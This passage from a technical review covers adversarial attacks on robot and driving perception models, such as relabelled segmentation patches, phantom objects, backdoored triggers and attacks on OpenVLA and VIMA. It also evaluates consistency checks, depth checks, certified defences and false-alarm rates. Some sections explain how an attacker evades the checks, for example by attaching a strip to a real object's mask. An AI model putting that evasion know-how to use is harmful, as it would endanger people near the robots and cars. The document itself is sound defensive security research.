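| Wang, Song and colleagues, pixel noise | Full access to the model | 5.9 boundaries lost | No net gain |
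| MIRAGE | Full access to the model | 4.7 boundaries lost | 1.9 boundaries gained |
| Zhang and colleagues, car and road | Part of the training data | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SAM | Part of the training data | 90.8% | 91.7% |

For the robot arm alone, the gap of 4.3 points could be chance. Even if the 400 attempts (100 images and four models) were independent, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points. But in ADVEDM's other tests with access to the encoder, removal did better than addition in 12 of 13 model-by-model comparisons. Adding an object therefore seems to have been somewhat harder than removing one for these models, and much harder for MapTR.

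Backdoors are the exception, plausibly because the model is trained to make the error. An attacker who works on a finished model has to supply enough visual evidence for an object that is not there. A backdoored model has learned from false labels to report the object when the trigger appears, so the trigger alone is enough.

When attackers know less about the model, their success at adding objects appears to fall more than their success at removing them. ADVEDM tested commercial models whose encoders the researchers could not inspect, using images altered with four public encoders in the hope that the effect would carry over. The success rate fell by about 19 points for removal and about 30 for addition, even though the researchers doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Their developers have since replaced all three, so these rates are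 weak evidence about current models.

MIRAGE gives no better evidence that false objects carry over to another model. Wang, Song and colleagues fed the images made for MapTR to VAD, a driving model that plans directly from camera images. The images meant to add boundaries shifted VAD's path by 0.45 metres on average. The pixel-noise and roadside-patch attacks each shifted it by 0.44 metres, although neither had added more boundaries than it removed on MapTR. The shift therefore probably had little to do with false boundaries.

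To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs less knowledge of the model but more access to its supply chain. Zhang and colleagues designed their triggers on a substitute model, and the choice of substitute made little difference. The attacker still has to get poisoned images and labels into the training set. TrojanRobot needs no training data from the robot, but someone, such as a contractor who sets up the system, has to install the extra module.

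### How often a false object changes the plan

A false object does no harm if the planner ignores it. The share of attempts in which it changes the plan is

$$P(\text{plan changes}) = P(\text{object appears}) \times P(\text{plan changes} \mid \text{object appears}).$$

If the segmenter reports the phantom in 60% of attempts and the planner reacts to 30% of the phantoms it receives, the plan changes in 18% of attempts. A better segmenter would lower the first rate, and a more careful planner would lower the second. ADVEDM's rates for the robot arm combine the two. MIRAGE's results cover both stages, but the published averages do not link a changed plan to a particular false boundary.

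Wang, Song and colleagues ran a standard route planner on MapTR's output and counted a *false stop* when the route ended more than 5 metres short of its goal or strayed more than 3.5 metres sideways from the clean route. When the aim was to add boundaries, MIRAGE caused false stops in 33% of scenes, pixel noise in 25% and the patch in 5%. The 8-point gap between MIRAGE and pixel noise could be chance, because with 100 scenes each the margin of error is about 12 points if the results are treated as separate samples. Pixel noise caused false stops even though it left the planner with fewer boundaries overall, and MIRAGE also caused them in 33% of scenes when its aim was to *remove* boundaries. A false stop is therefore a sign of a damaged map, and phantom boundaries are only one possible cause.

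They classify 93% of MIRAGE's plans as unsafe in the test for adding boundaries. This figure is alarming but not very informative, because they count even the slightest increase in the planner's cost over the clean map as unsafe. By that standard, the patch made 87% of plans unsafe even though it barely changed the number of boundaries.

Attacks can succeed much less often on a real arm than in a simulator. TrojanRobot's three main attacks succeeded in 35%, 56% and 44% of attempts on a UR3e arm with 18 everyday instructions, compared with 86% to 90% in simulators. The simulators ran different planners, so the physical setup doesn't explain the whole difference. Part of the difference arises because the real robot often failed even without an attack, completing 59% of its tasks on average and only 31% with the weakest of the four vision models. A robot that often misses the object it should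 pick up will also miss the one an attacker has chosen, so the attack's success rate may rise when someone installs a better vision model.

### Running the test on a robot's own segmenter

A useful test includes controls that most of these studies lack. For each saved scene, the tester chooses a region of bare table and compares the following images:

- the original image, run twice if the model's output varies
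- the image with random noise of the same strength as the optimised change
- an image optimised to add an object in the chosen region
- an image optimised to erase a real object
- new photographs of the same table with shadows, wet marks or reflections, and no attack

Testing with random noise shows whether the optimisation matters or whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The new photographs are worth including because they need no access to the model and because MIRAGE found its false boundaries among the same kind of everyday changes. Wang, Song and colleagues also found imaginary and missing boundaries in ordinary, unaltered driving pictures.

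Besides the entries recommended for patch tests, testers should log whether a mask appeared in the chosen region and whether the other masks stayed the same. A tester with access to the model should first use it to make the attack images, which approximates the worst case. Repeating the test with images made using a different model then gives a result closer to what an outsider could achieve.

A failed attack proves little by itself. Someone who tested MapTR only with pixel noise would have wrongly concluded that no attack could add a boundary to its map.

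## Checking the segmentation map against the camera image

Relabelling a patch changes the segmentation map but not the RGB image, so a program that compares the two has a good chance of finding the patch. This is a *consistency check*, a test of whether two sources show the same objects. In the earlier example, an attacker gives the block's ID, 5, to 1,000 pixels of bare table. If that patch appears while the robot is running, it should fail all six checks described below.

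That prediction comes from working through the example, and none of the studies in this section tested a check against relabelled patches on a mask-based planner. Wu and colleagues suggest redundant sensors and attack detection for future research, but the only defence they tested repairs reworded instructions. Most of the published tests use street scenes in which an attacker altered the whole picture, and a single false object may be harder to detect.

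### Pieces, area and borders

The check that takes the least compute uses only the map. For each ID, a program counts the connected pieces of the mask and the pixels in them. Before the attack, object 5's mask is one piece of 400 pixels that fills its bounding box. Afterwards, the mask is two pieces totaling 1,400 pixels, which fill 16% of their bounding box.

Counting pieces alone would cause many false alarms, because anything that passes in front of an object can split a correct mask. If a part of the arm 6 columns wide crosses the middle of the block, the mask breaks into two pieces totalling 280 pixels. But occlusion only removes pixels, so under a fixed camera, an object lying still on the table cannot look larger than it does uncovered. A rule that requires both a second piece and a larger total area would therefore not be triggered by the arm but would still detect the patch. The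 rule needs an exception for the object in the gripper, which looks larger as it rises towards the camera. A team should also set the rule's limits using images that include the arm, which VIMA-Bench hides from its RGB images by default.

The second check compares the border of each piece with the image. A real object usually differs in colour from the table around it, while the border of the patch crosses plain table. This program measures the difference between the pixels just inside each piece and those just outside:

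```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import ndimage

rgb = np.full((128, 256, 3), 180.0)        # grey table
rgb[50:70, 40:60] = (200, 30, 30)          # red block
seg = np.zeros((128, 256), dtype=np.uint8)
seg[50:70, 40:60] = 5                      # the block's mask
seg[20:45, 180:220] = 5                    # the relabelled patch

pieces, n = ndimage.label(seg == 5)
for i in range(1, n + 1):
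    m = pieces == i
    inside = m & ~ndimage.binary_erosion(m)
    outside = ndimage.binary_dilation(m) & ~m
    diff = rgb[inside].mean(axis=0) - rgb[outside].mean(axis=0)
    print(m.sum(), round(np.abs(diff).mean(), 1))
# 1000 0.0     the patch
# 400 106.7    the block
```

On a real table, wood grain and shadows would raise the first score above zero, and a grey block on a grey table would lower the second score. For patterned objects, comparing neighbouring pixels one pair at a time works better, because averaging can cancel out the differences.

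*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested edge agreement on driving scenes. A single network computed a segmentation map and a depth map from each picture. A program then extracted the edges from the picture and both maps, and used SSIM to score how well each of the three pairs agreed. It raised an alarm when at least two of the three scores fell below thresholds set on clean pictures. The table shows the percentage of altered pictures it detected when the thresholds allowed false alarms on 5% of clean ones. Strength is roughly the average change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255.

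| Pictures and change | Strength 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, one-step attack (FGSM) | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 |
| KITTI, many-step attack (PGD) | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI, salt-and-pepper noise | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 |
| Cityscapes, many-step attack (PGD) | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |

The check's detection rate for the weakest changes to the KITTI pictures was 5% or 6%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate, so it did not detect these changes. Klingner and colleagues write that it reliably detects all changes from strength 8 upwards, but their KITTI results contradict this. KITTI also supplied only 200 validation pictures, so about ten clean pictures determine the 5% threshold.

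Using only the agreement between picture and segmentation map, their program still detected 98% of one-step attacks at strength 4 on Cityscapes. Reducing the edges of picture and depth map to a yes or no at each pixel lowered the average detection rate on Cityscapes from 75% to 54%, which is a reason to measure contrast, as the program above does. Even on clean pictures, the edges of picture and map had an average SSIM of only 0.21. Pictures contain shadows and textures that a map should leave out, so a check should test whether each mask border has an image edge, without requiring a mask border at every image edge.

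Their score would probably miss the patch on the table because it averages over the whole picture. On an image of VIMA's size, with SSIM windows 11 pixels wide, a common choice, only about 4% of the windows contain any of the patch's border. Even if agreement in all those windows dropped from perfect to zero, the score would fall by 0.04, which may well be less than the usual difference between two clean pictures. Klingner and colleagues warn that their method could miss local changes and suggest running it on parts of the picture. Scoring each mask piece separately serves the same purpose.

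### Appearance against a stored record

The third check tests whether the pixels inside a mask still look like the object. When the map is trustworthy, the program saves a record of each object's appearance, such as a colour histogram or a CLIP vector. The histogram for object 5 would be almost entirely red. After the attack, only 400 of the mask's 1,400 pixels (29%) are red, and none of those are in the second piece.

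VIMA already receives some of these records, because its instructions contain pictures of the objects to handle. Other objects on the table need a separate record.

Checking appearance matters most when the attacker follows the outline of a real object. Suppose object 5 is red and the attacker also gives its ID to exactly the pixels of the green bowl. The new border follows a strong image edge, and a depth camera would confirm that something solid is there, but half or more of object 5 is now green. The check is weaker if the table holds a second red object, and it will raise false alarms when the light changes or the robot turns an object over.

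### Overlap with a second segmenter

The fourth check runs another segmentation model on the same image and compares its masks with those in the map. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The IoU is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. If the second segmenter finds the block correctly, the IoU for object 5 falls from 1 to 400/1,400, or 0.29.

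A check for VIMA should compare boxes as well as masks, because VIMA uses boxes. The smallest patch that Wu and colleagues allow has 338 pixels on an image of this size, which lowers the mask IoU to 0.54. A single stray pixel at the far end of the table lowers the mask IoU only to 0.998, but it stretches the box as far as a large patch would. The box IoU is about 0.05 or less in both cases. Segmenters that have not been tampered with also produce specks, so the check should remove these before comparing boxes. The planner has to use the cleaned map too, or the specks will still reach it.

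Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmenter in this way. A box and a mask count as consistent if their IoU exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and both models give the object the same name. Let $c$ be the number of consistent pairs, $N_{\text{det}}$ the number of objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ the number from the segmenter. The score for the picture is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

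$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}} = \frac{c}{N_{\text{det}}}, \quad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{c}{N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

They attacked six detectors and five segmenters on 1,000 driving pictures from BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 16/255, and tested the check on all 30 detector-segmenter pairings. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 50%. Every pairing exceeded 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

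These attacks caused many false and missing objects, so there were many mismatches to lower the score. A single phantom lowers it much less. If a table holds ten objects and a patch stretches one of them, nine pairs still match and $C$ is 0.9. If the table holds only the block and the bowl and the attacker adds a patch with an unused ID, $C$ is 0.8. Both tables would pass a threshold of 0.75, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of one already high enough to cause false alarms. On a robot, the check should raise an alarm for each object that fails to match rather than average over the picture.

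The choice of the second model also matters. Attacks optimised against Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) reduced the accuracy score of Mask R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of Mask2Former, which has a different backbone, fell from 21.0 to 9.4. Chen and colleagues still found that similar models make good pairs, because the two fail in different ways and their outputs disagree. That disagreement helps expose an attack that causes chaotic outputs, but an attacker who wants one particular phantom needs both models to output that same object, and two similar models seem more likely to do so. A second segmenter with a different backbone therefore looks like the safer choice for a robot.

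An older study, *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives some reason for optimism. Xiao and colleagues altered street pictures so that a segmenter returned a chosen image, such as a drawing of Hello Kitty, in place of the road. The alterations rarely produced the same result in another segmenter, even one with the same architecture whose training had started from different random values. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who measured any loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues measured whether the second segmenter returned the attacker's chosen output, which is closer to the case of a phantom in a chosen place.

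Xiao and colleagues' own check needs no second model. It cuts two overlapping squares out of the image at random, segments each separately and measures how well the results agree where the squares overlap. In an unaltered image, objects mostly keep their labels when their surroundings change. The attacks they studied depended on the surroundings, so the labels in the two squares tended to disagree. For one of the two attack methods, the AUC on Cityscapes was 92% to 97% with one pair of squares per image and 100% with five or more.

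As published, this check could not find a relabelled patch, because it makes its own segmentation of the image and does not use the map that the planner received. Its 512-by-512-pixel squares are also larger than VIMA's whole image. A team could adapt the check by comparing its masks with the planner's map, but it would then be a second-segmenter check.

### Change since the last frame

The fifth check compares the current map with an earlier one. The two masks of any object the robot has not touched should be nearly identical. When the patch appears, the IoU between the old and new masks of object 5 is again 0.29, and the centre of its box moves about 31 centimetres. At 10 frames a second, the block would have to travel at about 3 metres a second with nothing pushing it.

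VIMA receives one observation of the table per move, so the robot has normally moved something between two observations. The check must therefore account for which object the robot handled and where it should be now. It can also wrongly report an attack when a person moves an object, although a robot should probably detect that change too.

A patch that is present from the first frame causes no change between maps. Comparing each map with only the previous one also misses a patch that an attacker enlarges slowly. A patch that grows by 20 pixels per frame reaches 1,000 pixels in five seconds, but the first step enlarges the block's mask by only 5%. Comparing each map with one stored at the start of the task detects this slow growth.

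Checking whether an object persists across frames is more useful against phantoms that last only briefly. In the 2020 study *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla stop in the middle of a road by inserting a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. At 10 frames a second, such a sign appears in one or two frames. A robot that waited for five consecutive frames before it used a new object would have ignored the sign, but it would also respond to real objects half a second later. That delay makes sense for objects to pick up but would be dangerous for new obstacles, such as a hand entering the workspace.

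Persistence does not prove that an object is real, though. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes attacks with anamorphic images, which are flat pictures that look solid from one viewpoint. In the driving simulator CARLA, every attempt at 7 to 8 metres succeeded, in both sunny and cloudy conditions. According to the paper, a slow car gives its camera enough frames for the illusion to build up. The attacks also worked on several detectors, so a second detector using the same camera would not necessarily have helped. A second camera probably would, because an anamorphic image looks distorted from other viewpoints. VIMA's frontal and top-down views could serve this purpose if a program checked that each object in one view had a counterpart in the other.

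### Agreement with depth

The last check needs a depth camera. It uses the depth measurements under each mask piece to compute the piece's typical height above the table. If the block is 4 centimetres tall, its piece has a height of about 4 centimetres, while the patch has a height of about zero. The same test detects a projected shape or a white rectangle painted into the image.

Some real objects also fail the depth check. A sheet of paper has almost no height, and shiny or transparent objects often leave holes in the depth data. The robot needs a list of objects that may be flat, but an attacker who knows the list can imitate one of them.

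The depth has to come from a separate measurement. Klingner and colleagues computed depth from the same image as the segmentation map, so one altered image could mislead both. With a real depth camera, their three-way comparison can also show which source was changed. If an attacker changes only the map, it no longer matches the image or the depth, but those two still match each other. This fails if the segmenter reads an altered image, because the image and map then agree on the phantom object and the unaltered depth data appear to be wrong.

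*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) uses depth differently, to find ghost objects in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner used on cars. A real object blocks the laser, so the space behind it, its shadow, should contain no measured points. A ghost that an attacker has injected into the data casts no shadow. The method wrongly flagged some real objects because points from larger objects behind them fell inside their shadows, and it missed ghosts where the scan already had gaps. A crowded table would probably cause it to flag real objects, and shiny objects would probably cause it to miss ghosts.

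A depth sensor is of little use if the robot overrules it. Nassi and colleagues also made the Tesla brake by projecting a pedestrian onto the road, even though the car had radar and ultrasonic sensors. They suspect that the manufacturer chose to trust the camera whenever it detected an obstacle, which is sensible when ignoring the camera could mean hitting someone. *Ghost Attack* (2026) calls the weakness a "depth-collapsed" sensing flaw and applies the idea to face recognition. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor among the field's overlooked problems.

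### Detectors that look only at the picture

Some detectors look for signs of an attack only in the camera image. They cannot find a relabelled patch in the segmentation map, because relabelling leaves the image unchanged.

They can still be useful against other phantoms. Nassi and colleagues trained four small neural networks to judge whether a detected object was real, based on its light, context, surface and apparent depth. The combined system, GhostBusters, recognised 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms in their test. It was built for roads, so a robot arm would need its own training pictures of projected and printed objects on a table.

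A more recent detector is designed for robots, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) start from two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, keep their trained features fixed and train a new final layer. Their FGSM results show that segmentation is fragile, as the overlap with the segmentation of the clean image fell from 1.00 to 0.10 as the attack grew stronger. But this overlap measures damage to the segmenter, and they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

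The validation results are hard to trust as reported. In the ten training rounds shown for each network, accuracy is always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0. A validation set of only three images would explain this, and the other scores are consistent with that. In nine of ResNet-50's ten rounds, the scores match those of a detector that gives the same answer for every image. Sharawy and colleagues describe ResNet-50's learning as stable, but such a detector would also look stable.

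They did not test the detector on edited segmentation maps, with a robot planner, or against an attacker who knows about it, although they mention that such attackers have beaten many earlier detectors. The paper therefore gives no reason to rely on this detector to protect a mask-based planner.

### Which check should catch which attack

The table gives the expected results for the block and the bowl, based on how each check works. Nobody has measured them. In the last column, the same white rectangle appears in both the image and the map, either because the segmenter read an altered image or because the attacker edited both. The rectangle has an unused ID in the map.

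| Check | Rectangle with ID 5 on bare table | Bowl's exact pixels given ID 5 | Rectangle with unused ID on bare table | White rectangle in image and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces and area | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image edges along borders | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stored appearance | Yes | Yes | If unknown objects count as failures | If unknown objects count as failures |
| Second segmenter, same image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it ignores the rectangle |
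| Change between frames | If it appears mid-task | If it appears mid-task | If it appears mid-task | If it appears mid-task |
| Depth camera | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three checks take very little computation and together catch most relabelled patches, so there is little reason to omit them. The main reason to add a depth camera or a second viewpoint is the case in the last column, where the phantom appears in both the map and the image.

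If a white rectangle is only in the image and covers a listed object, the appearance check would notice it.

None of the six checks would help against the cup in *ADVEDM*, which had no mask.

### How many false alarms a robot can tolerate

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a paper can make a robot unusable. If a check wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of clean frames and runs $f$ times a second, the expected number of false alarms per minute is

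$$60 \, f \, \alpha.$$

At 10 frames a second and a rate of 1%, that is six a minute. Klingner and colleagues allowed a rate of 5%, and their system ran at 20 frames a second, which would make it 60 a minute.

Almost all of the alarms would also be false. Suppose a phantom appears once an hour for one second and the check catches it in all ten frames. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check would also raise about 360 false alarms in that hour, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real and an operator would soon stop looking at them.

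Running several checks produces more false alarms if any one of them can raise the alarm. Six independent checks with a 1% false alarm rate each would flag 5.9% of clean frames, or about 35 a minute. Requiring two checks to fail together, or the same check to fail in several consecutive frames, reduces false alarms. However, errors are correlated from frame to frame. If the second segmenter mislabels a shiny bowl in one frame, it will probably mislabel it in the next hundred. Three failures in a row will therefore happen more often than the roughly once in 28 hours expected if errors were independent.

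The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check less often. A planner like VIMA needs a correct map only when it is about to choose a movement, so a task with three moves needs three checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of tasks will have one. The disruption depends on what the robot is designed to do after an alarm.

A claim of zero false alarms should include the number of clean images tested. If a check passes $n$ independent clean images without an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 images the limit is 0.3%, or nearly two false alarms a minute at 10 frames a second. The images should show different scenes, because 1,000 consecutive video frames of one table provide little more evidence than a single image.

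### Attackers who know about the check

A check that works against an attacker who doesn't know about it may fail completely once the attacker plans for it. As a simple alternative to their own method, Xiao and colleagues blurred the picture and tested whether the segmentation changed. At first this performed about as well as the random squares. When they optimised the attack to survive blurring, the AUC fell to 0% in some settings, meaning the attacked pictures looked less suspicious than the clean ones.

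The check using random squares was much harder to defeat. Its AUC stayed near 100% even when the adapted attack tried to fool the segmenter on the whole picture and on a random selection of squares at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker cannot prepare for every possible square. This is good evidence for making a check unpredictable, but their attacks changed the entire segmentation map. A phantom that occupies one small region might depend less on its surroundings and survive the cropping more often.

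Klingner and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the network and added edge agreement to the attacker's goals. The detection rate for PGD at strength 8 on KITTI hardly changed, from 74% to at most 77%. They conclude that knowing about the check does not help, because an attacker cannot easily ruin the outputs and keep them consistent at the same time. That explanation is plausible, but someone who wants a single phantom is not trying to ruin the outputs. The two goals then conflict much less, so the result may not apply to this attacker.

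An attacker who can write masks directly has an even easier task, because it needs no optimisation. The attacker can get past the count of pieces by attaching the patch to the block as a strip 20 pixels high along its right side, which keeps the mask in one piece. If the strip is $w$ columns wide, the IoU with the true mask is $20/(20+w)$ and the centre of the box moves by $w/2$ columns.

| IoU threshold | Widest strip that passes | Shift of the box centre |
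|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 columns | 10 columns, about 3.9 cm |
| 0.8 | 5 columns | 2.5 columns, about 1 cm |
| 0.9 | 2 columns | 1 column, about 0.4 cm |

The block is about 7.8 centimetres wide at this scale. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker can move the centre of the box to the edge of the block, where a suction cup would probably fail, but with 0.8 the centre stays well inside. A strict threshold therefore limits how far the box can move even when an attacker evades the check. It also causes more false alarms, because segmenters can place an object's edges differently even without an attack. A team can find the strictest workable threshold by comparing its two segmenters on a few hundred clean scenes.

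The check also needs trustworthy inputs, because an attacker who can forge both images and masks can make them match. Where possible, the program that runs the check should receive its image directly from the camera and run after every other step that could alter the map.

### The missing experiment

Testing these checks on a mask-based planner would not be difficult. A tester could run the patch conditions described earlier for VIMA, plus the bowl-shaped patch and the attached strip, each with and without the checks.

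The masks should come from a segmenter, not the simulator. The simulator's masks are perfect, so an unaltered map would almost never fail a check, and the measured false-alarm rate would be far lower than on a real robot. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 clean scenes with no false alarms, or more scenes if any occur.

The results should include the detection rate for each check and each kind of patch, and how far undetected patches moved the planned pick point. They should also include the success rate in clean scenes with the checks on, because a robot that stops at every alarm could detect every patch and still complete fewer tasks than an unprotected robot.

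## Other defences, and what the robot should do when a check fails

A consistency check can stop a robot from acting on a relabelled patch, but the robot must still finish its task. Wu and colleagues suggest five safeguards for further research: asking a person for help when the robot is uncertain, training on altered inputs, redundant sensors, defences from research on adversarial attacks, and models that restore the original input. They tested only restoration, and only on reworded instructions, so their results don't show whether any of these safeguards works against phantom objects. Training on altered inputs and asking for help look the most useful for a mask-based planner, if the training includes damaged segmentation maps and the person can see the table. Defences that remove patches from the camera image cannot repair a map that an attacker edited after segmentation.

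### Restoring the original input

In the restoration test, a GPT-based agent received a reworded instruction, tried to recover the original, and passed the result to VIMA. The test used the Visual Manipulation task, with 50 scenarios per condition. The unprotected rates come from the main experiment, with 150 scenarios each.

| Rewording | Success without restoration | Success with restoration |
|---|---|---|
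| None | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Simple | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Longer | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| New adjectives | 66.7% | 88.0% |
| New nouns | 66.7% | 86.0% |

Restoration raised the average under rewording from 69% to 89%. Wu and colleagues report a remaining loss of 7.0%, but the loss calculated from their figures is 9 percentage points.

The agent also had an easy version of the problem. Its prompt contained 30 worked examples from the same task, reworded by the same four methods. VIMA's instructions follow a fixed pattern and use a small vocabulary, so few original instructions could match any given rewording.

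A segmentation map has no such pattern to fall back on. Wu and colleagues suggest using a diffusion model to restore attacked images, but this would not remove a relabelled patch, which is only in the map. The closest equivalent for a map is to discard it and segment the image again, which works if the image is intact and the attacker does not control the second segmenter.

### Training on the right errors

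VIMA's training with random false detections did not prepare it for relabelled patches, which damage the tokens of real objects. A team that retrains VIMA should damage the map itself and let VIMA's own code compute the boxes and crops. The scripted demonstrations still supply the correct action, whatever the map looks like. The training data would need:

- stretched masks for the target, the container and irrelevant objects
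- masks with some or all of their pixels erased
- phantoms with their own ID that stay in place for a whole episode
- versions of each error in one camera view and in both

VIMA could learn to rely on the token whose crop matches the instruction when one view is intact. If both views are damaged, the input may no longer contain the target's position, and training would only teach VIMA to guess. VIMA has no output that means "do not move", so a separate check has to handle those cases.

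Wu and colleagues describe the aim of robust training as $f(x+e)=f(x)$, meaning the output should not change when a disturbance $e$ alters the input $x$. Their disturbances include slight shifts and rotations of the image. That makes sense for a model that names objects, but a planner that outputs positions has to respond when objects move in the picture. If VIMA learned to ignore a shift of 13 columns, it would also ignore a block that had really moved 5 centimetres.

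An experiment on a policy without masks suggests that the choice of training errors matters a lot. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA with optimised patches in a simulator. After training on ordinary image corruptions, the robot recovered in 7.7% of episodes on long tasks (2 of 26), the same as with no defence. Training on images with optimised patches raised this to 41–49% when the retrained policy took over early, with no clear loss on clean images. The test patches were new but came from the same attack method, so the result does not show protection against other kinds of attack.

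Training on optimised patches takes a lot of compute. According to *IPG* (2025), an object detector has so many possible patch placements that generating a new patch at every training step is impractical. Relabelled rectangles avoid this problem because they need no optimisation.

### Removing patches from the image

A patch-removal program looks for a suspicious region in the RGB image, covers or repaints it, and passes on the result. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences and two certified ones, mainly against patches that hide people from a detector. The average detection score was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three.

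These scores are a poor guide to white rectangles, because some of the defences look for properties that a white rectangle lacks. One method, LGS, looks for strong variation between neighbouring pixels, which a white rectangle has only at its edges. Another, Jedi, looks for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$. Every pixel inside a white rectangle has the same brightness, so $H$ is 0. A piece of wooden table with 16 equally common brightness values has an entropy of 4 bits. A program that flags high entropy would therefore be more likely to flag the bare table than the white rectangle.

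Zheng and colleagues found Jedi fairly robust to attackers who know about it, because lowering a patch's entropy also makes it worse at hiding people. That reasoning does not apply to phantom objects, which only have to look like objects and don't need a high-entropy pattern.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a removal method on a blank patch in 40 simulated tasks. The method looks for regions that hold OpenVLA's attention for reasons other than the robot's arm. It then tries several local edits, such as blurring or repainting, and keeps the one that best reduces this attention while making the next action less uncertain.

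| Image | Success without defence | Success with defence | Overlap between edited region and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Plain grey patch | 67.9% | 59.2% | 0.8% |
| Optimised patch | 0.0% | 52.9% | 50.8% |

The defence almost never found the grey patch. Missing it did no harm in itself, because the patch lay on the background and barely affected OpenVLA. However, the defence edited other parts of the image instead, and success fell by 8.8 points. That is about the margin of error with 240 runs per condition, but a patch of shuffled pixels led to a similar fall, so the drop is probably real. Most of the drop came from the longest tasks.

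OpenVLA has no segmenter, so this experiment cannot show how a blank patch would affect a mask-based planner. If a segmenter reports the patch as an object, failing to detect the patch is no longer harmless.

Speed is another obstacle outside simulation. Every 20 control steps, the method spends about 5.9 seconds comparing edits, and a real arm would have to pause during that time.

Removing a patch can also create new errors. Zheng and colleagues found that filling a patch with black generally worked for their detectors. But SAM marks anything that stands out, including a black rectangle, so repainting the region to match the surrounding table seems safer. In photographs of printed patches, PAD, one of the best methods, also tended to mistake people for patches. On a robot, this could remove a hand from the planner's input.

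### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change particular results. The method in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) makes several copies of the image and hides different parts of each. It fills in the hidden parts, segments every copy and combines the results.

In the *recovery* version, the method divides the image into blocks the size of the largest patch and leaves each block visible in only one copy. Suppose a patch can affect at most three of seven copies. If all seven would label a pixel "table" without the patch, at least four still do with it, so "table" wins the vote.

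The *detection* version arranges the copies so that at least one hides the patch completely. If the ordinary segmentation matches the segmentation of every copy at some pixel, it matches at least one that the patch could not influence. A disagreement may mean there is a patch.

Both versions are poorly suited to a tabletop, because the permitted patch can be larger than the objects. The largest patch Wu and colleagues allow is 38 by 77 pixels on VIMA's images, and the block in the earlier example is 20 by 20. With recovery, a block inside one grid square would be visible in only one of the seven copies. The other six would probably show filled-in table, and the vote would erase the block. With detection, hiding the real block would change the segmentation just as hiding a phantom would, so real objects would set off alarms. A smaller size limit would help, but the guarantee would no longer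 cover larger patches.

Zheng and colleagues note that certified defences for detectors also need limits on the number and size of patches. With one patch, the two certified defences they tested scored about 69 on one detector, compared with 87 for the best uncertified methods. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the segmenter's output, not later changes to the map.

### When a robot should ask for help

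The first safeguard on Wu and colleagues' list is KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). KnowNo has a language model propose up to four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, with the scores adding up to 1. The robot acts if exactly one option scores above a threshold, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

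The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses scenes with known answers. Let $s_i$ be the model's score for the correct option in scene $i$, and call $1-s_i$ the error score. For $N$ scenes and an accepted failure rate $\epsilon$, the method sorts the error scores from smallest to largest and takes

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest error score}.$$

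It then keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose a team has 19 scenes and accepts a failure rate of 20%. It takes the 16th smallest error score, because $20 \times 0.8 = 16$. If that error score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.30. When a new scene comes from the same source as the 19, its error score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest 16, in which case the robot keeps the correct option.

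This reasoning holds even if the language model's scores are inaccurate, but the new scene must resemble the old ones, and an attacker can make sure that it doesn't. The example below uses invented scores for the instruction "Put the block into the container".

| Objects on the planner's list | Score for green bowl | Score for white box | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and bowl | 0.90 | – | Uses the bowl |
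| Block, bowl and phantom white box | 0.52 | 0.41 | Asks |
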